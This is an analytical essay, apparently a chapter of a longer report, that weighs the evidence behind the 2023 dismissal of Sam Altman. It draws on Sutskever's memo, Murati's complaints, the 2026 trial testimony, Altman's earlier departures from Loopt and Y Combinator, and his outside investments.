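The earliest written complaint that Musk's lawyers put to Altman at the trial was written six years before his dismissal. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and spent the following weeks negotiating over who would control it. Musk wanted majority ownership, full control and to be chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published many of the founders' emails in response to his lawsuit. Altman also wanted to be chief executive.

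On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to both men. They told Altman that they "haven't been able to fully trust" his judgments during the process, according to the email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. They said they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether his main motivation was really artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, and how AGI connected to his "political goals". The Mendocino Voice reported that when Molo asked Altman on 12 May 2026 what those goals were, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

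The complaint about changing reasons resembles what colleagues later said of Altman. But Brockman and Sutskever did not accuse him of saying anything untrue, and people's reasons for wanting a job can shift during a long negotiation. They also feared that Musk could end up as a dictator in control of AGI. They admitted that "we did not speak our full truth during the negotiation", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk replied that he had had enough.

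Both men then worked with Altman for another six years, and Brockman was loyal enough to quit on the day the board dismissed Altman. The message is therefore mainly evidence about Sutskever. It shows that he had doubts about Altman long before 2023, which he tolerated for years. He raised those doubts with Altman directly and asked all four founders to meet that same day to discuss them, whereas in 2023 he went to the directors in secret.

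### Murati's complaints to Altman

Murati, too, began by complaining to Altman himself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, in which she listed her objections to how he ran the company. She apparently gave it directly to him.

She wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was creating chaos, and that the company talked about focus but kept changing priorities and moving people around under pressure from above. The document said that OpenAI's main stated goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman held that it did not matter how the company got there. She asked him to bring his concerns to her, because she did not want to "find out from others". She also wrote that he contradicted himself, often telling her that a team or a person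 was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong.

Murati's criticism is some of the best evidence on Altman's management because she wrote it more than a year before the dismissal, when she had no lawsuit to consider or competing company to promote. She was also writing to Altman himself, who could have disputed any errors. The passages Field quotes describe an impatient chief executive who went around his chief technology officer and acted on impressions he had not checked, but they do not accuse him of lying.

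The document also shows that Altman had a warning. If he kept going behind Murati's back after reading it, he could not easily say later that he did not know she objected. Sutskever made a more serious claim in his memo, that Altman retaliated against her for giving feedback, though it is unclear whether he meant this feedback.

### How the complaints reached the directors

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year before he acted, and he said at the trial that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He eventually took his concerns to Toner, though the two had not spoken often that year, and had several conversations with her, McCauley and D'Angelo.

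The directors asked Sutskever for evidence only after those conversations. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told Molo that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, though it might have come from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. He remembered being asked something like whether he had screenshots. D'Angelo has explained his vote less than the other two have.

The memo therefore compiled support for opinions that Sutskever had already given the directors. Nobody had asked him to investigate whether those opinions were correct. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". The memo could be accurate and still leave out evidence in Altman's favor.

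Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He said he was worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman, his co-author from 2017. The secrecy is understandable if Sutskever was right about Altman, but it meant that the two men he was accusing could not point out mistakes in the memos.

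Murati also talked to the directors. Toner testified that these conversations were "a significant factor" in the decision to dismiss Altman, Field reported. But when The New York Times reported that Murati had complained to the board about Altman's management, she denied it, according to Fortune (2024). Her denial could be technically true if the directors approached her and she only answered their questions, but it would have given most people the wrong idea of her role.

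Sutskever and Murati are very probably the two unnamed executives Toner mentioned in her 2024 interview. If so, they were not independent witnesses, because they had discussed Altman with each other for a long time before either spoke to the board.

### What the memo alleged

The first page of the memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". It said the company was losing trust and productivity as a result, according to Fortune (2026).

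Of these charges, only lying resembles the lack of candor the board later cited, and the people Altman had allegedly lied to were mostly his own staff. A chief executive can undermine a subordinate openly, by overruling her in front of her team, and can set two people against each other without lying, for example by giving them the same job. Directors may dismiss a chief executive for such conduct, but it would not show that he had misled the board.

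Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, went through several of the memo's examples with Sutskever in October 2025. One was the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Most of the others were about relations among the executives.

| Episode | What the memo alleged | Sutskever's source | Would it show dishonesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei and Murati | Altman set them against each other | Murati | Only if he told them untrue things |
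| Dario Amodei against Brockman and Sutskever | Altman took no firm position on Amodei's demands | Unstated, but Sutskever was involved | No, it describes indecision |
| Jakub Pachocki and Sutskever | Altman lied, undermined Murati and Sutskever, and set the two men against each other | Partly his own conversations with Altman | Yes, if Altman knew his statements conflicted |
| Murati's feedback | Altman subtly retaliated against her | At least partly Murati | No, it describes mistreatment |

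The memo used its headings loosely, as the episode involving Dario Amodei shows. Amodei and his sister Daniela were senior figures at OpenAI who left to found Anthropic, so both examples that name them were already old by 2023. According to the memo, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Eddy asked why Sutskever had blamed Altman for something Amodei wanted. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for "not accepting or rejecting" Amodei's conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, though he also said he did not know exactly what they were.

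A clear refusal might well have prevented a long quarrel. But Altman could have had ordinary reasons to delay, such as hoping to keep both Amodei and Brockman at the company. Sutskever's answer does not suggest that Altman deceived anyone about it.

The example of Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, is more serious. Asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him, so this part of the memo does not depend on Murati. Presumably he learned from Pachocki what Altman had told Pachocki, although he did not say so. Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had perceived the conflict as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were close to harassment, the two lawyers argued, and Sutskever never answered.

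Altman might have changed his mind between the two conversations, said something vague that each man heard as a promise, or given both men firm assurances while knowing he could not keep both. Only the last of these is lying, so it matters that the question was left open. Settling it would require the dates and wording of what he said. Sutskever was also badly placed to judge Altman's motives, because the dispute concerned his own standing at OpenAI.

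It is unclear from the public testimony what Altman supposedly did to retaliate. According to the memo, a colleague named Diane Yoon attended meetings between Altman and Murati. The memo also included a screenshot of a review Murati had written of Altman. "Subtle" retaliation is hard to prove even with a full record because, for example, a chief executive who stops inviting someone to meetings may be punishing her or may have found her less useful there.

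### How much did Sutskever check?

Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" in preparing the memo, and that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wanted to "paint a picture" from many small pieces of evidence. As with Toner's list of incidents, such pieces strengthen one another only if they are independent, and a grudge or misunderstanding on Murati's part could have affected nearly all of the evidence in the memo.

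A screenshot of Altman's own message is better evidence than a rumor because it shows his words, no matter who supplied it. Some of the memo's images showed texts between Altman and Brockman. But the person who took a screenshot may have left out context, such as an earlier message that changes the meaning or a later one in which Altman corrects himself. Some of Murati's material, such as her review of Altman, was also her own account of events, and a screenshot doesn't make an accusation more reliable.

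The memo named several people who might have supplied missing information, and in places suggested that the directors talk to them. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up its suggestions about two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. As far as he knew, nobody on the board spoke to Peter Welinder, whom the memo listed as a witness. Sutskever himself had not talked to Yoon. When Eddy asked why he had not approached any of these people, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

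He gave the same answer about a claim concerning Brockman's earlier career. He had heard it from Murati and never checked it with Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me", he said. As with the GPT-4 Turbo story, he later saw the value of firsthand knowledge but did not say that any of the memo was wrong.

These admissions weaken the memo more than the underlying complaints. Sutskever was passing on much of what Murati had told him, but by Toner's account the directors had also heard from Murati herself. She knew firsthand how Altman had treated her, so they did not need Sutskever to vouch for her on that subject. However, they lacked an account from anyone outside the pair. Yoon could have said whether the meetings went as Murati described, and Pachocki could have said what Altman had promised him. Neither conversation would have taken long, although each would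 have increased the risk that Altman found out.

Sutskever himself called the process "rushed", and thought this was because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". That is a little unfair coming from him, because he was also a director. He had been considering the dismissal for much longer than the few weeks the independent directors spent discussing it, so he had more time than anyone to check the evidence. He also worked at the same company as most of the people who could have helped.

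### Their testimony at the trial

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026 and confirmed the memo's main accusations. He said Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Reuters reported that Sutskever had been gathering evidence for about a year, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* said months. In his deposition, he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and that he compiled the memo after the directors asked for screenshots. The simplest explanation is that he thought about the dismissal for a year and collected documents for a shorter time. If he did collect them for a year, the memo was less of a hasty reaction to that autumn's disputes, but it is harder to explain why he never checked them.

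Sutskever's financial interests are mixed. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and said in his deposition that he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties give him good reason not to harm OpenAI or its chief executive, which makes his criticism of Altman more believable. But a lawyer for OpenAI said that he also runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, and has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

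In her video deposition, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports her testimony that he created chaos and was at times deceptive with her and others. When a lawyer asked whether she perceived him as candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré. She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had set other executives against one another.

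Those last two answers are weaker evidence than her own description of the problem, because the lawyer supplied the words and she only agreed with them. Her answer "not always" is more informative. It was measured, when she could have said much worse, and it closely matches the board's claim that Altman was not "consistently" candid.

Murati also said her criticism was "completely management related", Peters reported. She had been asking Altman "to lead, and lead with clarity", and not to undermine her ability to do a very hard job. OpenAI could fairly argue from this that the executives were unhappy with Altman's style and that the directors mistook this for evidence of deceit. But management and honesty overlap here. If Altman told one executive that a project would go ahead and another that it would not, he managed them badly and misled at least one of them.

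Altman could have been avoiding confrontation rather than trying to manipulate people. A manager who dislikes confrontation may agree with whoever is in the room and hope that the problem goes away. Colleagues then leave with incompatible promises and blame each other when they find out, which is much the same effect Murati described. This would make Altman less calculating than the memo suggests, but it would not make his assurances any more reliable. It also fits the accusation of indecision over Dario Amodei better than lying does.

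In the published accounts of his testimony, Altman did not explain what he had said to Pachocki or how he had responded to Murati's feedback, though Molo may never have asked him.

### Why did they help bring him back?

Within three days of the dismissal, both executives had signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and Murati's signature came first. Their signatures are the most obvious argument for dismissing their complaints.

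Murati's messages from that weekend show her working closely with Altman. Field counted 78 texts between them in 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. She passed on what the directors were saying, told him things looked "directionally very bad", and hoped Microsoft's Satya Nadella could help undo the decision. When the board issued a second statement saying Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company, she apparently told Nadella she would not sign it.

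Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. She also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, The Standard reported. She gave the same explanation in a June 2026 interview, saying the company would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

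Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" after Altman's dismissal and said she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team that she had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind". Murati had reportedly told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much of that herself by telling the staff what she had told the directors.

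Toner had a point, because employees had heard only a one-line accusation and might have reacted differently if Murati, the chief technology officer, had said she shared some of the directors' concerns. But Toner was also explaining why her own plan had failed. The directors had relied on Murati's cooperation without making sure she agreed with what they were doing.

Sutskever said he changed sides because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. He testified in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly "either way" about the dismissal, so he had not foreseen their threat to leave for Microsoft. This helps explain why he had not considered the danger to OpenAI before voting. When Molo asked whether he had worried about losing his OpenAI shares, he said no. Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say what he thought the shares were worth at the time, which makes his denial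 harder to assess.

### Does their support for Altman weaken the complaints?

Between Friday and Monday, the two executives learned that most of the staff would leave if Altman did not return, but they learned nothing about whether he had told the truth. Sutskever had been choosing between Altman and another chief executive on Friday, but by Monday he thought OpenAI would not survive without Altman. He could want Altman back to save the company and still distrust him. Toner, who was willing to risk losing the company, disagreed with Sutskever about how much its survival mattered, but not necessarily about Altman's honesty.

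The executives' support for Altman's return is some evidence of how serious they thought the problem was. Anyone convinced that he was too dishonest to be trusted with powerful AI would have found it very hard to put him back in charge of it, even to save the company. Sutskever evidently thought Altman's faults were bad enough for dismissal but tolerable in an emergency. If Murati's testimony is right, she did not want him dismissed even before the emergency. Her complaints could be true without having justified the dismissal.

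Sutskever's testimony complicates her account, since he said the two of them had talked about removing Altman for a long time. She could have listened to him, agreed with his criticisms and still hoped the directors would make Altman behave better without firing him. That would explain her screenshots and her dismay at the result. Or she may have favored removal until she saw how the staff reacted. Her messages to Sutskever from autumn 2023 would probably show which explanation is right.

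Her change of sides casts more doubt on her account of her own role. She testified that the board had not been transparent about the firing, but on the Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She might have meant that they were not open with the staff, or that they explained themselves to her too late. Still, she seems to have minimized her role when it was inconvenient.

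There is little reason, though, to think she exaggerated her complaints about Altman. In 2023 she had good reason to play them down, because she was trying to get him reinstated and then worked for him for most of another year. Her 2022 document shows that she had already raised several of them with him directly. The document does not show him lying, so her testimony on that point needs support from people who have not yet given their accounts in public, especially Pachocki.

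In his memo, Sutskever also claimed that Altman had lost an earlier job, as head of the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior.

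## What happened at Loopt and Y Combinator before OpenAI?

Sutskever made this claim on the second page of his memo, so the independent directors probably read it before most of his examples from OpenAI. He was referring to Altman giving up the presidency of Y Combinator in 2019. Before that, Altman had run Loopt, a startup he co-founded as a student, where senior employees reportedly twice asked the board to remove him. Their complaints included deception, which makes them somewhat relevant to the charge OpenAI's directors made in 2023. At Y Combinator, the main complaint was that Altman was neglecting the firm for OpenAI, and the founders who confronted him say he could have stayed.

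### Loopt

Altman started Loopt in 2005, when he was a 19-year-old sophomore at Stanford. Its mobile app showed people where their friends were. He gave up a summer internship at Goldman Sachs to join the first group of startups that Y Combinator funded. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Social Radars, he said that without Y Combinator, Loopt would have remained "a dorm room project". The hosts, Jessica Livingston and Carolynn Levy, knew him well, because Livingston had co-founded Y Combinator and Levy had been Loopt's lawyer.

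The first iPhone was still two years away, and Loopt depended on mobile phone carriers for its location data. Levy sat in on Loopt's board meetings and remembered long, dull updates about the carriers. She thought Altman looked stressed during them. He told her he probably was, but he was also "incredibly bored". He said he had learned never again to run a company that depended on a few large businesses with total control over its future.

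Sequoia Capital, a prominent Silicon Valley venture capital firm, was an early investor in Loopt, which raised more than $30 million in all. Loopt had about four million registered users by 2010 but never became a big social network. Green Dot, which sells prepaid debit cards, bought it in March 2012 for $43.4 million. That was a disappointing result for a company with prominent backers, but not an embarrassing one for a first-time founder in his twenties.

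### The complaints to Loopt's board

The Wall Street Journal published *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* in December 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It reported that a group of senior Loopt employees had twice urged Loopt's board to fire him over what they described as "deceptive and chaotic behavior". They were also unhappy that he spent time on side projects while the company was struggling. Loopt's board kept him, with Sequoia's support, until the sale to Green Dot.

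Hagey, the Journal reporter, also describes the two appeals to the board in her Altman biography, *The Optimist*, but the book and the article may draw on some of the same interviews.

"Chaotic" is easier to believe than "deceptive", since many startups run by people in their early twenties are chaotic. It is also less relevant, because a founder can be disorganized without misleading anyone. "Deceptive" is much closer to what OpenAI's directors alleged, but it is a judgment of Altman's conduct rather than an incident that anyone can check.

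Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, gave the Journal a partial defense of Altman. He said that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait in an entrepreneur with very ambitious plans, and added that it "may or may not lead one to stretch". If Jacobstein is right, Altman could sincerely make statements that turned out to be wrong.

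Loopt's directors heard the complaints but kept Altman, which is some evidence in his favor. They could question him and examine the company's records, and they knew the people complaining. If he had been deceiving them as well as his staff, they would have had good reason to act. OpenAI's directors said they could not rely on him, but the public accounts of Loopt contain no similar statement from its board.

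Sequoia, however, had reasons to support Altman that had little to do with how he managed Loopt. He was finding investments for the firm, and the Journal reported that he helped it invest in Stripe, a payments company that became one of its most lucrative investments. Sequoia later helped arrange Loopt's sale to Green Dot, another company it had backed. Given Altman's value to the firm, Sequoia could have believed much of what the employees said and still decided not to lose him over a small company.

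In August 2010 Steve Boom became Loopt's president, which changed Altman's role in running the company. The directors may have been responding to the complaints, or they may simply have wanted an experienced manager. The minutes of Loopt's board meetings would probably show which, and whether the employees used the word "deceptive" at the time or only years later.

### Y Combinator and its president

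Y Combinator is a startup accelerator, a firm that invests small sums in very young companies in exchange for a share of each, then advises them intensively for several months. It accepts companies in groups called batches, and each batch ends with Demo Day, when the founders present to other investors. Paul Graham, Livingston and two others started it in 2005 with eight companies. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase later went through it.

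Y Combinator's president helps choose the companies and advises many of them personally. Altman told The Social Radars that he spent "a shocking amount" of his time fighting with startups' investors on the founders' behalf, and that he found this more draining than anything else he did there. He remembered much of his time at Y Combinator as a blur of phone calls about other people's problems, usually at companies that never succeeded. Graham has described the work similarly. He also thinks the firm grew mainly because founders told their friends how much it had helped them, so a president founders could not reach might damage it fairly quickly.

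Graham ran the firm until 2014, when he retired and chose Altman to replace him. In March 2026 he explained the choice to his wife, Livingston, and to Levy in The Social Radars' *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026). He said Altman reminded him of the young Bill Gates within a minute of their first meeting in 2005. He considered nobody else for the job and spent about a year persuading Altman to take it. He reasoned that Altman always gets what he wants, so if Altman could succeed only by making Y Combinator succeed, the firm could not fail.

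Graham now thinks his mistake was not telling Altman that he couldn't work on anything else. Altman started a series of side projects, some of them Y Combinator's own, including research on a universal basic income, a plan to build new cities and, in 2015, OpenAI. He also changed the firm by recruiting founders who had not applied and taking on more companies in fields such as energy and biotechnology. By Graham's account, Altman broke no agreement by starting OpenAI while he was president, but the two jobs became harder to combine as OpenAI grew.

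### Three accounts of his departure

Altman stopped being president of Y Combinator in March 2019. The firm explained little at the time, and the circumstances stayed private for more than four years. The Journal reported that even some of his closest associates did not know about them, including Peter Thiel, who backed Altman's first venture fund.

The Washington Post published its version on 22 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return. According to Gulf News' reprint, *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to give Altman "the boot" because he was concerned that Altman put his own interests ahead of the organization's. The Post attributed this to three unnamed people. Its sources also said Altman was absent so often that he annoyed his colleagues and some of the startups he was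 supposed to help. Graham did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

A month later, the Journal reported that the time Altman spent at OpenAI had "riled longtime partners", who began to lose faith in him as a leader, and that the firm's leaders asked him to resign. This time Graham commented. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me", he said, but he thought "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had "agreed immediately".

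Graham went further in May 2024, stating publicly that Y Combinator had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI (Business Insider, *Y Combinator founder says Sam Altman wasn't fired*, 2024). In the 2026 podcast, he, Livingston and Levy said they had felt that Altman was neglecting Y Combinator. By their account, after OpenAI announced that it was creating a for-profit company with Altman as chief executive, they had a "heart to heart" with him and asked whether he agreed that they needed to find a successor. He said he totally agreed. Geoff Ralston, already a partner at Y Combinator, took over.

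| | The Washington Post | The Wall Street Journal | Graham and Livingston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the account? | Unnamed people familiar with the events | Unnamed people, with comments from Graham | The founders who dealt with Altman |
| Who confronted Altman? | Graham | The firm's leaders | Both of them, though Graham gives Livingston the larger part |
| What did they want? | His departure | His resignation | A choice between the two jobs |
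| Why? | Absence, and putting himself first | Time spent at OpenAI, and partners' loss of faith in him | He could not do both jobs properly |
| Could he have stayed? | Not indicated | Not indicated | Yes, if he had given up running OpenAI |

Altman's own account of how he left Y Combinator is much harder to find. When Livingston and Levy interviewed him in 2024, they asked for his fondest memories of Y Combinator, then moved on to OpenAI without asking about his departure. The closest thing to an account from Altman is the March 2019 announcement that he was becoming Y Combinator's chairman so that he could concentrate on OpenAI.

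### Did Y Combinator fire him?

In all three accounts, Y Combinator's leaders started the conversation, their main grievance was the time Altman gave to OpenAI, and he could not carry on as before. The dispute over whether he was fired is partly about what the word means. Graham's first reason for rejecting it is that Altman agreed immediately, which is a weak reason because people often agree to resign when their bosses ask them to, and they have still lost their jobs. Altman describes himself as "extremely not a fighter", so his quick agreement is little evidence of what would have happened if he had refused.

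Graham sometimes uses the word "fire" loosely. Earlier in the same podcast, he said Altman had once planned to "fire" Thiel from Y Combinator, by which he meant removing Thiel's name from a list of unpaid advisers.

His second reason is better. If Altman could have kept the presidency by handing OpenAI to someone else, the founders objected to his having two jobs, not to Altman himself. They said in 2026 that they would have been "psyched" if he had chosen Y Combinator. If they had concluded that he was dishonest, they would hardly have offered to let him stay, let alone hoped he would.

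There is some reason to doubt this. Graham published his statement within days of Toner's interview, when Altman's record was under attack, and his comment as printed in the Journal five months earlier did not mention a choice. Graham and Livingston are also old friends of Altman's. Livingston was one of OpenAI's original backers, and in 2024 Altman thanked her for a kind message she had posted the week he was dismissed. The choice may also have been mostly a formality, because Altman had already agreed to become OpenAI's chief executive when they offered it, and they could probably guess which job he would pick.

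Still, Graham and Livingston took part in the conversation and are the only people who have described it under their own names. They also say plainly that Altman let the firm suffer, so their account is not especially flattering to him. Their account of what they told him deserves more weight than those of unnamed people who may have heard about it afterwards.

Y Combinator no longer had Altman's full attention, but the accounts conflict on whether the firm had also lost confidence in him. Some partners may have wanted him gone because they no longer trusted his leadership, while the two founders wanted only a full-time president. In that case, the reporters who spoke to partners and the founders themselves would each have given an honest but incomplete account. Emails between Graham, Livingston and the partners from early 2019 would show whether anyone discussed his honesty.

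The Post's charge that Altman put himself first may be a harsher description of the same facts. Colleagues may well call a president selfish if he keeps missing meetings because he is at another organization. One of the newspaper's sources said Altman saw OpenAI as his life's mission. Altman said he held no equity in it, so ambition explains his absences better than money does.

### The chairmanship

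The way Altman announced his departure from Y Combinator is more relevant to candor than his reasons for leaving are. The Journal reported that he proposed becoming chairman "to smooth his exit" and announced the change in a post on Y Combinator's website before the firm had approved it. The partners never agreed, and someone later removed the announcement from the post.

If the report is accurate, Altman made a false public statement about his own position. He also had a motive, because a move from president to chairman looks like a promotion or a graceful step back, while an ordinary departure would have made people ask why he was leaving.

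Altman may also have believed his claim to the chairmanship. He was parting from Graham and Livingston on friendly terms, and if he suggested the role and they did not object, he could have taken that as consent and assumed the partners' approval was a formality. Or Graham and Livingston may have agreed informally, and the partners then refused. Neither founder's statement about the word "fired" resolves this. It would help to know what Altman had in writing when he published the post, and how long the firm left the claim on its website. The longer it stayed up, the more it looks as though Y Combinator was content with a polite fiction that also spared it awkward questions.

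This episode is quite similar to a later allegation that in 2023 Altman told an OpenAI director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, when McCauley had said no such thing. In both stories he treated other people's agreement as settled before they had given it, and he stood to benefit if the others went along. Two such stories are stronger evidence than one, but each relies mostly on unnamed people. The chairmanship also attracted little attention until reporters began looking into his past in late 2023.

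### How the story reached OpenAI's directors

Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". He said Altman had managed the firm badly by "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other".

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever where this came from. He said he got it from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not checked the story with Lightcap. The directors were therefore reading Sutskever's account of what Murati said Lightcap had told her, and the testimony does not show how Lightcap knew.

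A story can change a good deal as people pass it on. Lightcap might have said that Y Combinator's partners were fed up with Altman's side projects, and by the time this reached the memo, it could have become a claim that Altman was dismissed for the same misconduct Sutskever saw at OpenAI. Or Lightcap might have said exactly what Sutskever wrote. Lightcap's own account would be easy to obtain and would settle the question.

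Later evidence supports some of the passage. Graham confirmed the many new projects, and he and Livingston confirmed that the firm suffered. "Pushed out" is a one-sided but not absurd description of an ultimatum. No account from a named source supports the claim that Altman set people against each other at Y Combinator. The Post quoted someone who had worked closely with him describing "subtle manipulation that sows division between individuals", but it did not say where they had worked together.

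"Similar" is the most misleading word in the passage. Sutskever's first accusation in the memo was that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. He did not say that Altman had lied at Y Combinator, but a director reading quickly could easily have concluded that Y Combinator had already removed him for dishonesty. That belief could have strongly influenced how the director judged ambiguous screenshots.

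It is unknown whether the passage influenced the directors. They did not mention Y Combinator in their public statement, and Sutskever had been discussing Altman with them before he wrote the memo. The directors could have phoned Graham or Livingston, who would presumably have said they had wanted Altman to choose. But both were friends of Altman's and might have told him about the call.

The press reports came too late to help the board. The Post's appeared five days after the board voted to remove Altman, and the Journal's came out a month after that. By the trial in May 2026, the old disputes were public, and Axios reported that Musk's lawyers used criticism from Altman's earlier career in cross-examination. American courts generally do not let lawyers use a person's past acts to prove that he behaved the same way on a particular occasion, but they often let them ask a witness about past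 conduct that bears on his truthfulness.

### What can the earlier complaints show?

The courts have good reason to be cautious. Someone who misled his employees in 2008 may be somewhat more likely to have misled his directors in 2023, but details about Loopt can't establish what Altman told anyone about GPT-4 Turbo. At most, the earlier complaints can affect how readily one believes the innocent explanation of a later incident when the direct evidence is balanced.

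How much weight these earlier episodes deserve depends on why they came to light. Reporters went through Altman's career looking for precedents because OpenAI's board had just accused him of a lack of candor. The Journal's article centered on the observation that he had lost the confidence of leaders at all three organizations he had run. That pattern is striking, but few chief executives have had their first startup examined this closely a decade after they sold it. Many of them would turn out to have former colleagues who wanted them gone, though nobody knows how many. Still, two separate appeals to a board by senior staff do sound unusual, even in an industry that is very tolerant of difficult founders.

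The dismissal may also have changed what people remembered. After reading that OpenAI's directors found Altman less than candid, a former employee who had thought of him as disorganized could start to recall the same events as deceptive. The dismissal also encouraged others to speak up. Three days later, Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, posted that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had treated others worse. Irving used his own name, which few of Altman's critics had done by then. He had also moved to Google DeepMind, a competitor, and the lines the Post quoted contain no examples.

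Other people defended Altman in the same report. Keith Rabois, a venture capitalist whose wedding Altman had officiated, attributed the hostility to envy of someone "young, successful and ambitious". Ron Conway, an investor who had known him since shortly after he founded Loopt, said he had never seen such loyalty from employees. Neither man was neutral. People who knew Altman well kept giving him more responsibility, which is some evidence in his favor. Graham had watched him run Loopt for years and still chose him for Y Combinator. But Graham wanted someone who would make the firm succeed, and the quality he remembered admiring was Altman's ability to get what he wanted, so his choice is weak evidence of Altman's candor.

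If some of Loopt's senior employees did tell its board at the time that Altman was deceptive, they reached that view more than a decade before the accusations at OpenAI and independently of Murati, Sutskever and Toner. That would make the later accusations somewhat more believable, because much of the evidence from OpenAI is less independent: Sutskever and Murati had compared notes. The Loopt complaints would add more support if the employees had described under their own names what Altman said to them.

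The best-established complaint about Altman at Y Combinator, and one of the complaints at Loopt, is that he took on too much and neglected the job he already had. Someone with that habit would also be likely to forget to tell his directors about a product launch or a fund he controlled. So the memo's comparison may help Altman's defense as much as it hurts him, at least against the allegations of withholding. That habit does not explain the alleged false statements, because being overstretched does not usually lead someone to report an approval nobody has given.

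The Post's sources also complained that Altman had personally invested in startups he found through Y Combinator, using a fund he had set up with his brother. They said this was separate from the reasons for his departure.

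## Were Altman's outside investments a conflict of interest?

Altman kept investing in startups after he left Y Combinator, and several companies he backed have done business with OpenAI. By any ordinary definition, that gave him conflicts of interest. The evidence is mixed on whether he hid them from the board. A former director testified that Altman had disclosed his stake in Helion, his largest known investment, but other directors reportedly felt they knew too little about his other investments. The largest deals that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial came after November 2023, so they can't explain the dismissal.

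### Disclosure, recusal and approval

A conflict of interest arises when someone who makes decisions for others has a personal stake that could affect those decisions. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier has a conflict as soon as his company considers buying from it, even if he would have recommended that supplier anyway. The term describes his position and does not imply that he has done anything wrong.

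Organizations usually deal with conflicts of interest in three ways. The executive discloses what he owns, he recuses himself from the decision, and people without a stake approve the terms. Disclosure has to come first, because directors can't ask someone to step aside over an interest they don't know about. Approval by others is a weaker safeguard if they depend on the executive for information.

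### Why having no equity is a problem

Most heads of large technology companies hold much of their wealth in their own company's shares. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. His fortune is in other companies, including some of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. He has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit that he uses to invest further, so a fall in their value could both reduce his wealth and weaken the collateral for his borrowing.

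Suppose a chief executive owns 30% of a supplier, and his company overpays it by $10 million. His share of the overpayment is $3 million. Owning 5% of his own company would reduce that gain by only $500,000, and without a stake he would keep all of it. Equity in OpenAI would therefore not have removed Altman's conflicts, but a large holding would have given him a strong financial reason to protect the company. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives a valuation of $852 billion, which would make 1% of OpenAI worth about $8.5 billion, far more than his stakes in its business partners.

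Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI goes back to its origins as a nonprofit. The argument for this was sensible, since a chief executive without shares has less reason to put investors' profits ahead of the mission. But the argument holds only if he cannot profit from the company's decisions in some other way.

Altman now thinks he should have taken the stock. In an interview recorded in September 2026, he called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He said most people do not think about the world that way, meaning that they find it hard to believe anyone would turn the money down. That explains some of the suspicion, but his critics are also concerned, more concretely, that he can make money from OpenAI's decisions through other companies.

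### What did he own?

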